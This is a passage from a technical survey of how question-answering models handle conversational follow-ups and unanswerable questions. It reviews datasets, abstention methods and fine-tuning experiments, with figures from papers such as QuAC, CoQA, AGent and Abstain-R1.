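*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) paired crowdworkers as student and teacher to collect natural follow-up questions. The student saw a section's title and the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article, and asked questions to learn what the section said. The teacher saw the section and replied with a span from it or the null answer. Of the 98,407 questions, 20.2% had no answer in the section.

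In a sample of 100 questions, 86 made sense only in context. Of those, 61% referred to the article's subject, as in "When did he start painting?" about Cézanne, while 44% referred to something said earlier in the dialogue.

Sen and Saffari tested their models on QuAC questions without the dialogue. The four models trained on other datasets scored between 20.2 and 21.6 F1, and a model that always abstained would score 20.2. Four models with such different training are unlikely to score so close to that by chance, so they probably abstained on most questions. The model trained on QuAC scored 33.3 overall and 20.3 on the answerable questions, which implies that it abstained on about 85% of the unanswerable ones.

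Sen and Saffari compare the 33.3 with the 54.4 of an earlier BERT system built on the full dataset. The missing dialogue can't explain all of that 21-point gap. Choi and colleagues found that BiDAF++, a model older than BERT, scored 50.1 on the same development questions without the dialogue and 58.3 with information from the two previous turns, a gain of about 8 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, as on NewsQA, since QuAC sections average about 400 words and many don't fit into one of Sen and Saffari's windows.

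Even the 8 points may have little to do with working out what "he" or "that" means. Choi and colleagues marked the previous answers in the passage and gave the model the turn number. Adding the text of earlier questions before the new one brought no gain in their first experiments. The marked answers and turn number indicated where in the section the conversation had got to, which helps because the next answer is usually close to the last one. A program that used only the position of the previous answer, without the question or the passage, scored 31.2, nearly as high as Sen and Saffari's QuAC model.

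In *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), the person asking and the person answering could both see the passage, and only 1.3% of the 127,000 questions were unanswerable. The questions average 5.5 words. In a sample of 150, about half referred back to the conversation with a word such as "he" or "it", another 19.8% depended on the conversation without such a word, and the rest could stand alone.

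Yatskar trained BiDAF++ on each of the two dialogue datasets and on SQuAD 2.0, and tested every model on all three. The table shows the F1 scores, with the score for always abstaining in the last row.

| Trained on | Tested on QuAC | Tested on CoQA | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 60.6 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| CoQA | 31.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 34.3 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
| Always abstaining | 22.7 | about 1 | 50.1 |

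(The QuAC column leaves out the tenth of the questions on which people agreed least, which raises the floor from 20.2 to 22.7.)

On SQuAD 2.0, both dialogue models did far worse than a program that never answers. The CoQA model was trained on almost no unanswerable questions and probably returned a span nearly every time. If so, it scored about 76 on the answerable questions and zero on the others. The QuAC model was trained to abstain, but its training answers average 15 words, compared with 3 in SQuAD, so even its correct spans were probably too long to score well.

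On QuAC, the two transferred models had a higher F1 than a baseline that always abstains, but they did worse on a stricter measure, the share of questions on which a system does at least as well as an average person. The SQuAD 2.0 model scored 18.0% on this measure and the CoQA model 19.2%, while the baseline scored 22.7%.

A model can resolve every pronoun in a follow-up question and still be unable to answer it. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) points out that students in QuAC tended to ask some version of "Anything else?" when they ran out of ideas. Such questions made up 11% of Choi and colleagues' sample. The right answer is an interesting fact the teacher hasn't mentioned yet, but a model that sees only the question and the passage can't tell which facts the teacher has already mentioned.

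### One-word questions

The most extreme follow-ups are a single question word. In one CoQA passage, about the 2013 election for governor of Virginia, a candidate is expected to concede defeat in Richmond. The questioner asks what the candidates are running for, learns that it is governor, and then asks "Where?" The answer is Virginia, but without the earlier question, "Richmond" would be an equally good answer.

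In *What Do You Mean 'Why?'*, Hansen and Søgaard (2020) collected such cases from QuAC and CoQA and asked crowdworkers to write out the full question. Here are three of their examples.

| Earlier question | Answer | Follow-up | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the bombing? | San Diego's Edward J. Schwartz Federal Courthouse | When? | When was the bombing? |
| Did Ned have family? | Yes | Who? | Who was Ned's family? |
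| By who? | Unknown assailants | Where? | Unclear |

The follow-up question in the second row depends on both the earlier question and its answer. The earlier question mentions Ned, and the "yes" establishes that there is a family to ask about. In the third row, "Where?" could mean where the attack happened or where the attackers are now, and Hansen and Søgaard dropped cases like it. That left 4,175 examples, of which 1,164 were "Why?", the most common question.

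They then trained models to generate the full question from the earlier question, its answer and the single word. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a human version from 0 to 1. GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, scored 0.117 before fine-tuning and 0.391 after fine-tuning on 3,082 examples. Two crowdworkers' versions of the same question scored only 0.589 against each other, because a full question can include more or less detail and still be right. Three people ranked the versions for 100 cases and put the crowdworkers' question first 77.5% of the time and GPT-2's 19%.

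A different approach uses span extraction to recover what was left out. *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering* (Aralikatte, Lamm and colleagues, 2019) treats a sentence with missing words as a question about the text around it. The incomplete sentence goes in the question slot and the document in the passage slot, and the correct span is the text that fills the gap. For "I don't know how, but it did", that span is "The whole thing worked out", from the sentence before.

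The best earlier system had an F1 of 70.00 at working out what was left unsaid after question words that stand in for a whole question in New York Times sentences. BERT reached 85.10 after training on only about 1,400 examples, and 86.01 when Aralikatte and colleagues added examples of a related gap, the missing verb phrase in sentences such as "you either believe Seymour can do it again or you don't". Ordinary question-answering data helped with missing verb phrases but not with the question words. Training on a mixture of all their datasets, including the first SQuAD, brought the score on missing verb phrases to 78.66, against 72.89 for the best earlier system.

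The models also sometimes abstained when the text contained an answer. All 992 test sentences had a span that filled the gap, but the BERT model trained only on question words returned nothing for 58 of them, and the combined model, which scored better, returned nothing for 63.

The method works because newspaper writers leave the missing words nearby in one piece. In dialogue, as the case of Ned shows, part of the meaning may come from the question and part from the answer, so no single span covers both. Hansen and Søgaard cite an earlier span-based system whose F1 fell from over 0.7 on news to around 0.5 on conversation, which is partly why they chose to generate text. A recovered span would also need rewording before a model trained on complete questions could use it. "How the whole thing worked out" is close to a question, but "When San Diego's Edward J. Schwartz Federal Courthouse" isn't.

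### Rewriting the question before extraction

A model that can write out "Why?" in full can do the same for any follow-up question and pass the result to an ordinary span extractor. Vakulenko and colleagues built such a system. Their rewriter, also based on GPT-2, reads the new question with the five previous turns. If the user has asked where Xi'an is and got the answer "Shaanxi, China", the next question, "What is its GDP?", becomes "What is the GDP of Xi'an?" A program that only replaces pronouns could also do this. But the question after that, "What is the share in the province GDP?", has no pronoun to replace, and a full version has to supply both place names, as in "What is the share of Xi'an in the Shaanxi province GDP?"

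The rewriter was trained on about 35,000 QuAC questions that people had rewritten by hand. The span extractor was BERT-large, trained on complete questions. The test set contained 5,571 QuAC questions, about a fifth of them unanswerable.

| Input to the span extractor | F1 | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 54.97 | 65.84% |
| Pronouns replaced by a program | 57.59 | 66.20% |
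| Original plus the three previous questions | 57.87 | 71.50% |
| Rewritten by the model | 58.16 | 68.29% |
| Rewritten by people | 60.48 | 70.55% |

Automatic question rewriting raised the score by 3.2 points and human rewriting by 5.5. Adding the previous three questions instead did almost as well as the automatic rewriter and led to more correct abstentions, though Vakulenko and colleagues attribute those abstentions partly to a general tendency to give the null answer.

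Rewriting the questions brings only small gains because the extractor already answered many of them correctly. If an F1 of at least 0.5 counts as correct, it got 3,069 questions right in their original form and 3,335 after human rewriting. The net gain is 266 because the extractor got 612 questions right only after rewriting and 346 right only in their original form. The annotators judged that 4,905 of the 5,571 questions needed rewriting, but the extractor answered 54% of those correctly as the student had typed them.

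Vakulenko and colleagues conclude that the extractor tends to answer even when the question is incomplete. This probably explains some of the missed abstentions, but the passage also supplies some of what the question leaves out. In a section about Cézanne's early years, for example, "he" most obviously means Cézanne. They also ran their rewriter on a search task with 173 questions, where the system had to find relevant passages among some 38 million. Mean average precision, which rewards a system for ranking relevant passages high, rose from 0.172 with the original questions to 0.341 with the automatic rewrites and 0.405 with human ones. Leaving the subject out of the question hurt performance far more on this task, because there was no passage to supply it.

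### Role labels as queries

Some implicit questions come from software. In event extraction, a program finds the events in a text and identifies who did what to whom. *Event Extraction by Answering (Almost) Natural Questions* (Du and Cardie, 2020) uses BERT for this on ACE 2005, the corpus that Sulem and colleagues' test is based on. One model finds each event's trigger word. A second model then extracts a span for each role that this type of event can have. Its query can be the role's label alone, a short question built around the label, or a question based on the instructions for the corpus's annotators.

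| Query | Example for a transport event | F1 | F1 with the trigger added | F1 on unseen roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | agent | 46.74 | 50.89 | 61.85 |
| Short question | Who is the agent? | 47.19 | 50.89 | 64.26 |
| Guideline question | Who is responsible for the transport event? | 49.40 | 53.12 | 67.79 |

Turning the label into a grammatical question improved results by less than half a point, and made no difference once the query included the trigger. Adding the trigger, as in "artifact in sale", improved results by about 4 points with any of the three wordings. A sentence can describe several events, and the label alone doesn't identify which one the query is about.

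Du and Cardie trained each model on the wording they tested it with, so a model could learn "agent" as a code for a certain kind of span. To check this, they also tested on six roles that were absent from training, such as "victim" and "buyer", and the last column gives the results. Here the models had to rely on the meaning of the wording, and the guideline questions beat the bare labels by 5.9 points. Scores in this column are higher than in the others because the test used only sentences that contained these roles and did not require trigger detection, which can introduce errors. This is encouraging for keyword queries, but it doesn't show how a model trained on SQuAD 2.0's complete questions would treat "victim".

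Their trigger model did nearly as well without a question, because its task was fixed. It scored 72.39 F1 with "verb" in the question slot and 70.04 with the slot empty. The query was the same for every input, so the model had learned what to look for from the training labels.

Most sentences don't fill every role. Du and Cardie handle missing roles with BERT's null answer, but apply a stricter test at prediction time. The start and the end of a span must each have a higher probability than the opening token. All spans that pass are candidates, because a role such as "buyer" can have more than one filler. Du and Cardie then remove the weaker candidates with a threshold tuned separately for each role on development data. The threshold raised precision from 50.81 to 56.87 and lowered recall from 52.78 to 49.83, for a gain of 1.35 in F1.

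The resulting system extracted too few fillers in 54% of the sentences that contained an event and too many in 14%. On the same corpus, Sulem and colleagues' SQuAD 2.0 model tended to extract too many. The two tests differ in many ways, and some of Du and Cardie's missing fillers may belong to events that the trigger model overlooked. Still, Du and Cardie's model was trained on sentences in which roles were simply absent, and SQuAD 2.0 has few examples of this kind.

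### What a span label leaves out

In the Virginia conversation, a span extractor's training label for "Where?" marks "Virginia" as the answer. "Richmond" is as wrong as any other word under this label, although it fits another reading of the question. The label doesn't record that there were two readings. A null label also doesn't record whether the passage omits a fact, the question contains a wrong name, or the annotator couldn't tell what the person wanted.

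To learn to rephrase questions, a system needs examples in which somebody has written out the full question, such as those used by Hansen and Søgaard and by Vakulenko and colleagues. To ask a clarifying question, it has to notice that two readings lead to different answers and then ask which one the user means, for example the state holding the election or the city where the loser will speak. The dialogue datasets offer almost nothing to learn this from. QuAC's rules forbade teachers to write any text, so the closest they could come to a clarifying question was to signal that the student should, could or should not follow up. Students also rarely reworded an earlier question, doing so in 0.7% of the QuAC questions and none of the CoQA questions in Yatskar's sample.

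Generative models can write such a reply, but they also have to recognize when one is needed. Two works from 2026 approach this problem in different ways.

### Comparing the question asked with the question answered

An unsupported answer can correctly answer a different question. A model asked "Where did John marry?" might answer "New York", which is where he was born. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Answering the Wrong Question* that a model that fails to abstain when it should has usually replaced the user's question with one it can answer, for example by inventing a missing detail or accepting a false assumption.

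Their method, trace inversion, tries to catch the replacement in three steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The same model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question that it most likely answers.
3. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original question. One measures the similarity of their vector representations, one asks the model itself whether the two match, and one uses Granite Guardian, an IBM model for detecting unsupported text. If at least two find a mismatch, the system abstains.

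In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer. The model reconstructed the question as who is *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which can lead to an answer based on a stereotype about age. The vector comparison missed this small change, but Granite Guardian detected it.

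Gourabathina and colleagues compared their abstention method with five others, using four models and nine datasets. They measured the share of correct decisions, counting an abstention as correct whenever the model's answer would have been wrong. The table shows the average share over the nine datasets.

| Model | Best of the other methods | Trace inversion |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 51.9% | 70.2% |
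| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.4% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.4% | 73.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.8% | 76.2% |

Trace inversion had the best score in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. On the three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, the other methods scored on average 13 to 20 points lower than on comparable datasets where every question has an answer, while trace inversion scored 3 to 7 points lower.

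A system scores well on this measure by predicting its own mistakes, as in Kamath and colleagues' selective answering. Six of the nine datasets contain only answerable questions, so much of the gain comes from predicting wrong answers to these. The method also relies on the model's written reasoning to show how it understood the question, but Gourabathina and colleagues themselves cite studies finding that such reasoning can differ from what the model does.

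A literal comparison could also fail on implicit questions. If a model correctly takes "What is its GDP?" to mean the GDP of Xi'an, the comparison could count the two questions as a mismatch, causing the system to abstain. To avoid this, the comparison would need to include the dialogue or use a rewritten version of the user's question. The nine datasets contain no conversational follow-ups, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen.

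### Training a model to name what is missing

Trace inversion produces only a refusal. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to also say what it would need to know. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good reply says "I don't know" and points out that the question gives no value for y.

The model was based on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate 4,600 worked examples written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training favours those that earn more reward. About 30% of the questions in this stage were unanswerable.

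| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong or no explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the missing information named correctly | 1 |

A correctly formatted reply received one extra point in every case, and a second small model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. The reward is lower for a needless abstention than for a wrong answer, whereas SQuAD's scoring gives zero for both.

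Liang and colleagues tested the resulting model, Abstain-R1, on about 2,900 questions. They also trained versions that each left out one component. All figures are percentages, and the last column counts only replies that both abstained and correctly identified what was missing.

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Needless abstentions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Named what was missing |
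|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The version trained only with reinforcement learning abstained on nearly as many unanswerable questions as the full model but named the missing information in only 8.5% of them. Rewards were enough to teach the model when to abstain, but it needed written examples to learn to explain what was missing. A span extractor is trained much like the reinforcement-only version, but without even a reward for explanations, since its null label marks when to abstain and gives it no explanation to imitate.

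Abstain-R1 beat the far larger DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in the last two columns, though those two models answered 78% to 79% of the answerable questions correctly. Prompting can produce similar results without special training. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model given five examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, named the missing information in 60.1% of cases. It also made fewer needless abstentions than Abstain-R1 (15.0%) and answered 70.8% of the answerable questions correctly.

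Liang and colleagues studied only questions whose meaning is clear, leaving out vague references and unstated intentions. Their work therefore covers a question with an undefined y, but not a bare "Why?" or "birthplace". They also ended the test at the model's reply, without supplying the missing fact to see whether the model could then answer.

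## Changing the data used for fine-tuning

Many of the errors in the previous sections seem to come from what the negative training examples include and leave out. The direct way to test this is to keep the same model and change its training data. Most of the changes researchers have tried reduce the error they target, but fewer studies also measure the opposite error or test the retrained model on questions from another source.

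### Sentence pairs before SQuAD 2.0

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI, a dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs, and a third of them are neutral. Given "John was born in New York", the sentence "John was born in the United States" is an entailment, "John was born in Paris" is a contradiction, and "John married in New York" is neutral, because the first sentence gives no information about his marriage.

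Sulem and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on MNLI, removed the output layer that chose the label, and then fine-tuned the model on SQuAD 2.0 as usual. They also trained a version on the same MNLI pairs with only two labels, "contradiction" and "non-contradiction", where the second covers both neutral and entailment pairs. The table compares both with a model trained only on SQuAD 2.0. ACE-whQA is their test of short "where" and "when" questions about single sentences.

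| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | Three-label pairs first | Two-label pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, all | 80.96 | 81.92 | 82.60 |
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.53 | 84.63 | 84.12 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.40 | 79.23 | 81.09 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable | 62.39 | 71.68 | 78.13 |
| ACE-whQA, competitive | 20.80 | 46.40 | 26.00 |
| ACE-whQA, non-competitive | 28.46 | 75.61 | 47.15 |

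The two-label model scored 0.68 points higher than the three-label model on SQuAD 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant. On ACE-whQA, the two-label model abstained on 116 of the 246 non-competitive questions and 65 of the 250 competitive ones, while the three-label model abstained on 186 and 116. A developer who chose by the SQuAD 2.0 score would therefore pick the two-label model, even though its abstention rate on ACE-whQA was 20 to 28 percentage points lower.

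The neutral label may matter because it marks cases where the text doesn't give the answer, such as "When was the arrest?" asked of a sentence without a date. The two-label version trains the model to give the same output for missing information as for support, so it learns to detect only contradictions. This helps on SQuAD 2.0, where many unanswerable questions contradict the paragraph and the two-label model did best. It helps less when the sentence just omits the date. This explanation fits the scores, but Sulem and colleagues didn't test it directly by running a version that separated neutral pairs from the other two kinds.

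The two tasks also match only loosely. "Where did John marry?" names no place, so the passage can't support or contradict it. A reader has to fill in "New York" first and then notice that the passage doesn't say John married there. Non-competitive questions don't require this step because the sentence has no candidate to fill in. This could be why the three-label pairs helped less with competitive questions, more than half of which the model still answered.

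Abstaining more often can't explain the gain, because it would have lowered the score on answerable questions. That score rose by 9 points, or by 3 if the higher baseline on the researchers' poster is correct. Even so, the three-label model's F1 over all of ACE-whQA is about 64, lower than the 68 a program would get by always abstaining.

### What SQuAD 2.0's negatives add to SQuAD 1.1

SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to the answerable ones in SQuAD 1.1, so comparing models trained on each shows the effect of the unanswerable questions. Tran and colleagues did this with BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a BERT variant pretrained by hiding whole spans of text. They tested the models on answerable questions, first with the original passage and then with a misleading sentence added to it. For example, one question asks which body of water lies to the east, and the answer in the passage is the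 Colorado River. The added sentence names "Sea" as the body of water to the west.

The table gives F1 on answerable questions before and after the added sentence. For the last column, the researchers removed the null answer, so the SQuAD 2.0 models had to return a span.

| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, null answer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
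| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

With the null answer available, the SQuAD 2.0 models scored lower than the SQuAD 1.1 models on every test, by 6 to 10 points on the original passages and 9 to 13 points on the altered ones. The added sentence made the SQuAD 1.1 models switch from the right answer to a wrong span on 25% to 29% of all questions, compared with 8% to 11% for the SQuAD 2.0 models. On another 15% to 21%, the SQuAD 2.0 models switched from the right answer to the null answer, though their second choice was often the correct span.

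Without the option of a null answer, the SQuAD 2.0 models matched the others on the original passages and beat them by 5 to 7 points on the altered ones. Training on negatives therefore improved the ranking of spans, probably because each negative lowers the scores of a plausible but wrong span. Users get this benefit only if they know in advance that the passage contains the answer, or if they set a threshold that favours answering.

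Tran and colleagues then ran the same test on five other datasets, again with the null answer disabled. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Dataset | Original, SQuAD 1.1 | Original, SQuAD 2.0 | Altered, SQuAD 1.1 | Altered, SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.6 | 59.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.1 | 58.6 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
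| SearchQA | 27.1 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| NewsQA | 57.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 49.6 |

On altered passages, the models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, scored 3 to 5 points higher than those fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1 on four of the five datasets. HotpotQA is the exception because of SpanBERT, which scored 46.4 on its altered passages after SQuAD 1.1 and 32.3 after SQuAD 2.0. BERT and RoBERTa still scored higher on them after SQuAD 2.0, by 1.9 and 3.5 points. The improvement in choosing spans thus transfers to other data. The experiment did not test whether the improvement in abstaining also transfers, because every question had an answer and the models could not decline.

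A second attack targeted the SQuAD 2.0 models' tendency to abstain. Tran and colleagues turned the question into a statement, put "not" before an adjective, and added the result to the passage. For a question about which choice is typically left independent, they added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The question was still answerable because the original sentence with the answer remained. All three models' scores fell by 57 to 61 points, and on 38% to 45% of the questions the models switched from the right answer to the null answer. Tran and colleagues suspect that the models find the sentence most like the question and judge answerability from it alone. That strategy works on the lightly edited negatives in SQuAD 2.0.

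### Negatives from a generator and from a search

Automatically generated unanswerable questions can supplement or replace the human-written ones in SQuAD 2.0. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to edit answerable questions into unanswerable ones, using 17,475 pairs from SQuAD 2.0. In each pair, the same span was the answer to the answerable question and a plausible wrong answer to the unanswerable one. For example, the generator changed "runs" to "never runs" in "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?"

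"Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension" adds 69,090 generated unanswerable questions to the fine-tuning data. Each reading model trained first on these and SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions, then on the original SQuAD 2.0 data. F1 on the development set rose from 77.4 to 79.3 for BERT-base and from 81.3 to 83.0 for BERT-large. Doubling or tripling the number of generated questions added at most another 0.3 points.

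Raters judged samples of the added questions and found that 96% of those retrieved from other articles were truly unanswerable, compared with 65% of the generated questions. But the retrieved questions raised BERT-base by only 0.4 points, while rule-based edits raised it by 1.1 and generated questions by 1.9. One mislabeled example only shortens "do not" to "don't" in a question about what students pay, so the paragraph still answers it, even though it is labeled unanswerable. Closeness to the paragraph apparently mattered more than clean labels, and the final round of training on the original data may have reduced the harm from wrong labels.

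However, over half of a sample of 100 generated questions were negations. They give a model that already treats "never" as a sign of a missing answer more evidence for this shortcut, which raises scores on SQuAD 2.0. Zhu and colleagues report scores only on SQuAD 2.0 and don't separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so their gain could come from either kind and may not extend to other data.

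Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, kept the questions unchanged and looked for new passages instead. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each answerable question, retrieve the ten paragraphs from the rest of the dataset that share the most distinctive words with it. For SQuAD this gave 975,520 pairs.
2. Train six models on the answerable questions and some of these pairs, then keep only new pairs that at least two of the models try to answer. This left 89,432.
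3. Remove pairs that the paragraph may really answer, with a filter based on the models' confidence and 200 hand-labelled examples. This left 50,404.

Three experts read 100 of the final pairs and found that 6% had an answer after all, a rate similar to that of SQuAD 2.0. The researchers did the same for HotpotQA. They then fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on three training sets. Each figure below is the average F1 of the six models.

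| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD with AGent negatives | Trained on HotpotQA with AGent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, answerable | 84.55 | 86.96 | 59.06 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 79.16 | 29.63 | 46.13 |
| SQuAD, AGent negatives | 49.38 | 81.38 | 87.61 |
| HotpotQA, answerable | 51.05 | 63.26 | 77.75 |
| HotpotQA, unanswerable | 86.28 | 90.01 | 99.70 |
| HotpotQA, AGent negatives | 58.98 | 50.61 | 95.94 |
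| Natural Questions, answerable | 44.30 | 41.05 | 24.11 |
| Natural Questions, unanswerable | 60.55 | 78.66 | 84.20 |

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave unsupported answers to half of the unanswerable questions that AGent built from SQuAD. AGent pairs ordinary questions with a related paragraph that lacks the answer, as happens when a search engine returns the wrong page. After training on these pairs instead, the models answered 70% of SQuAD 2.0's human-written unanswerable questions. Models learn something from each kind that they don't learn from the other, and the researchers did not train a model on both, which would be the obvious next test.

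On Natural Questions, the unanswerable items are real searches, each paired with the first 800 tokens of a Wikipedia page that lacks the answer. Training on the unanswerable questions AGent generated from SQuAD raised abstention on these items from 60.55 to 78.66 and lowered scores on answerable questions by 3 points. Results on this test vary widely across the six models, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Training on the HotpotQA version raised abstention further, to 84.20, but those models found few of the answers that existed. This looks much like a general leaning toward the null answer, since they also scored 25 points lower on SQuAD's answerable questions than the models trained on SQuAD 2.0.

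Some of the abstentions counted as needless on Natural Questions are reasonable, because the dataset's usual conversion for span extraction gives the model only the paragraph with the answer, which can lack needed context. For "who dies in the lost city of z?", that paragraph summarizes a plot without naming the film. Tran and colleagues examined 100 wrongly declined questions for each of two training sets and found that context was missing in more than half of them.

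Tran and colleagues also noticed that models trained on AGent negatives declined to answer misspelled questions more often. They tested this by using a program to introduce typing errors, such as "Souh" for "South", into one to four words of SQuAD's answerable questions. With four misspelled words, RoBERTa-base's score fell from 92.2 to 71.9 after training on SQuAD 1.1, from 86.1 to 56.8 after SQuAD 2.0, and from 88.6 to 34.5 after SQuAD with AGent negatives. They do not settle on a cause. One likely reason is that a misspelled key word matches nothing in the passage, just as the key words of a question often match nothing in a paragraph retrieved from elsewhere. People often make typing errors in search queries, so this weakness would matter most for the queries that AGent otherwise handles best.

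### Training on swapped names

Welbl and colleagues compared two ways of producing training data from their name-swap attack, which found questions that BERT kept answering after a name in them had changed. In data augmentation, they swapped names at random and labelled the new questions null. In adversarial training, they searched for a swap that did not stop the current model from answering, and trained on the altered question. The total loss was the ordinary loss plus a quarter of the loss on the altered questions, and they tuned the null-answer threshold again for each model.

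The first column of figures is the share of questions for which the largest attack found a name that the model ignored.

| Model and data | Attack succeeded | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| with random swaps | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| with searched swaps | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| BERT-base, NewsQA | 37.3% | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
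| with random swaps | 20.8% | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| with searched swaps | 29.1% | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Random swaps were the better defence on both datasets, and they don't require a search for attacks. Welbl and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may overfit to the attacks it finds in the training set. They stress that overall F1 didn't suffer. With random swaps on SQuAD 2.0, however, F1 stayed at 76.5 only because a gain of 4.7 points on unanswerable questions offset a loss of 4.9 on answerable ones. Adversarial training lost only 0.7 points on answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, but 2.7 in NewsQA. Random swaps on NewsQA were the only case with no visible drawback.

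The defence also worked on names not used in training. With a new list of names, the attack succeeded on 51.7% of questions for the ordinary model, 20.7% for the model trained with random swaps and 23.8% for the model trained with swaps found by search. Training with random swaps also raised F1 by 3.7 and 1.6 points on two earlier sets of passages with misleading sentences.

A further test, by Welbl and colleagues, is closer to the problem of plausible wrong answers. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 questions whose paragraph contained only one person, one date or one number, so picking the only candidate was always right. They then tested it on paragraphs with several candidates. Adding random swaps to the training raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 on questions about people, from 58.2 to 65.6 on dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 on numbers. A control model without the mismatch between training and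 test scored 78 to 82, so the swaps closed between a quarter and a third of the gap. All these test questions had answers. As in the comparison of SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, negatives helped the model choose the right span, because they made it use more of the question than the type of answer it asked for.

### Training on hesitations and self-corrections

The questions in Disfl-QA contain interruptions and corrections, and T5 abstained on most of the answerable ones. Gupta and colleagues first tried to fix this with data generated by a program. It inserted into questions a wrong verb, adjective, adverb or name from the passage, or the start of another question about the passage, followed by a correction such as "no I mean". They then used up to 7,182 questions written by human annotators.

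| T5 fine-tuned on | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 35.21 | 90.06 | 61.64 |
| Program-made corrections, names only | 74.76 | 85.95 | 80.14 |
| Program-made corrections, all kinds | 78.86 | 85.96 | 82.27 |
| Human-written, a quarter of the data | 83.58 | 83.84 | 83.71 |
| Human-written, all | 86.40 | 86.53 | 86.46 |
| Original model with fluent questions | 91.38 | 87.67 | 89.59 |

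Fine-tuning with program-generated corrections more than doubled the score on human-written disfluent questions that have answers, and a single kind of correction brought most of this gain. F1 on unanswerable questions fell from 90.06 to about 86. However, part of the 90.06 was luck, because a model that abstains whenever a question sounds odd gets the unanswerable ones right regardless of their content. The fine-tuned models' score is close to the 87.67 that the original model reached on fluent questions.

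After fine-tuning on 5% of the human-written questions (roughly 360 examples), the score on unanswerable questions fell to 82.02, then rose back to 86.53 with the full set. The first examples seem to teach the model to abstain less often, and only later ones teach it when to abstain.

Rewriting each question into fluent form with a separate T5 model worked slightly better than direct training, scoring 87.19 overall. Rewriting also helped an extractor trained on complete questions to answer follow-up questions. Gupta and colleagues don't report how the retrained models do on ordinary fluent questions, so it is unknown whether retraining made them worse at those.

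### Training on several datasets at once

All the changes so far start from one dataset. *MultiQA* tested whether training on a mixture makes a model more general. BERT-base gave an exactly correct answer to 78.0% of SQuAD questions after training on 75,000 SQuAD examples, but to only 60.4% after training on 75,000 NewsQA examples. Training on a mixture of the same total size, with 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, worked almost as well on unseen datasets as training on the best single source for each. This is practical because developers rarely know beforehand which source will be best.

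More data helped modestly. Increasing the mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised exact match on five unseen datasets by 26% on average. Much of that average comes from DROP, a dataset of questions that need arithmetic or counting, where the score rose from 6.3 to 11.3. The relative gain on the other four was between 8% and 17%.

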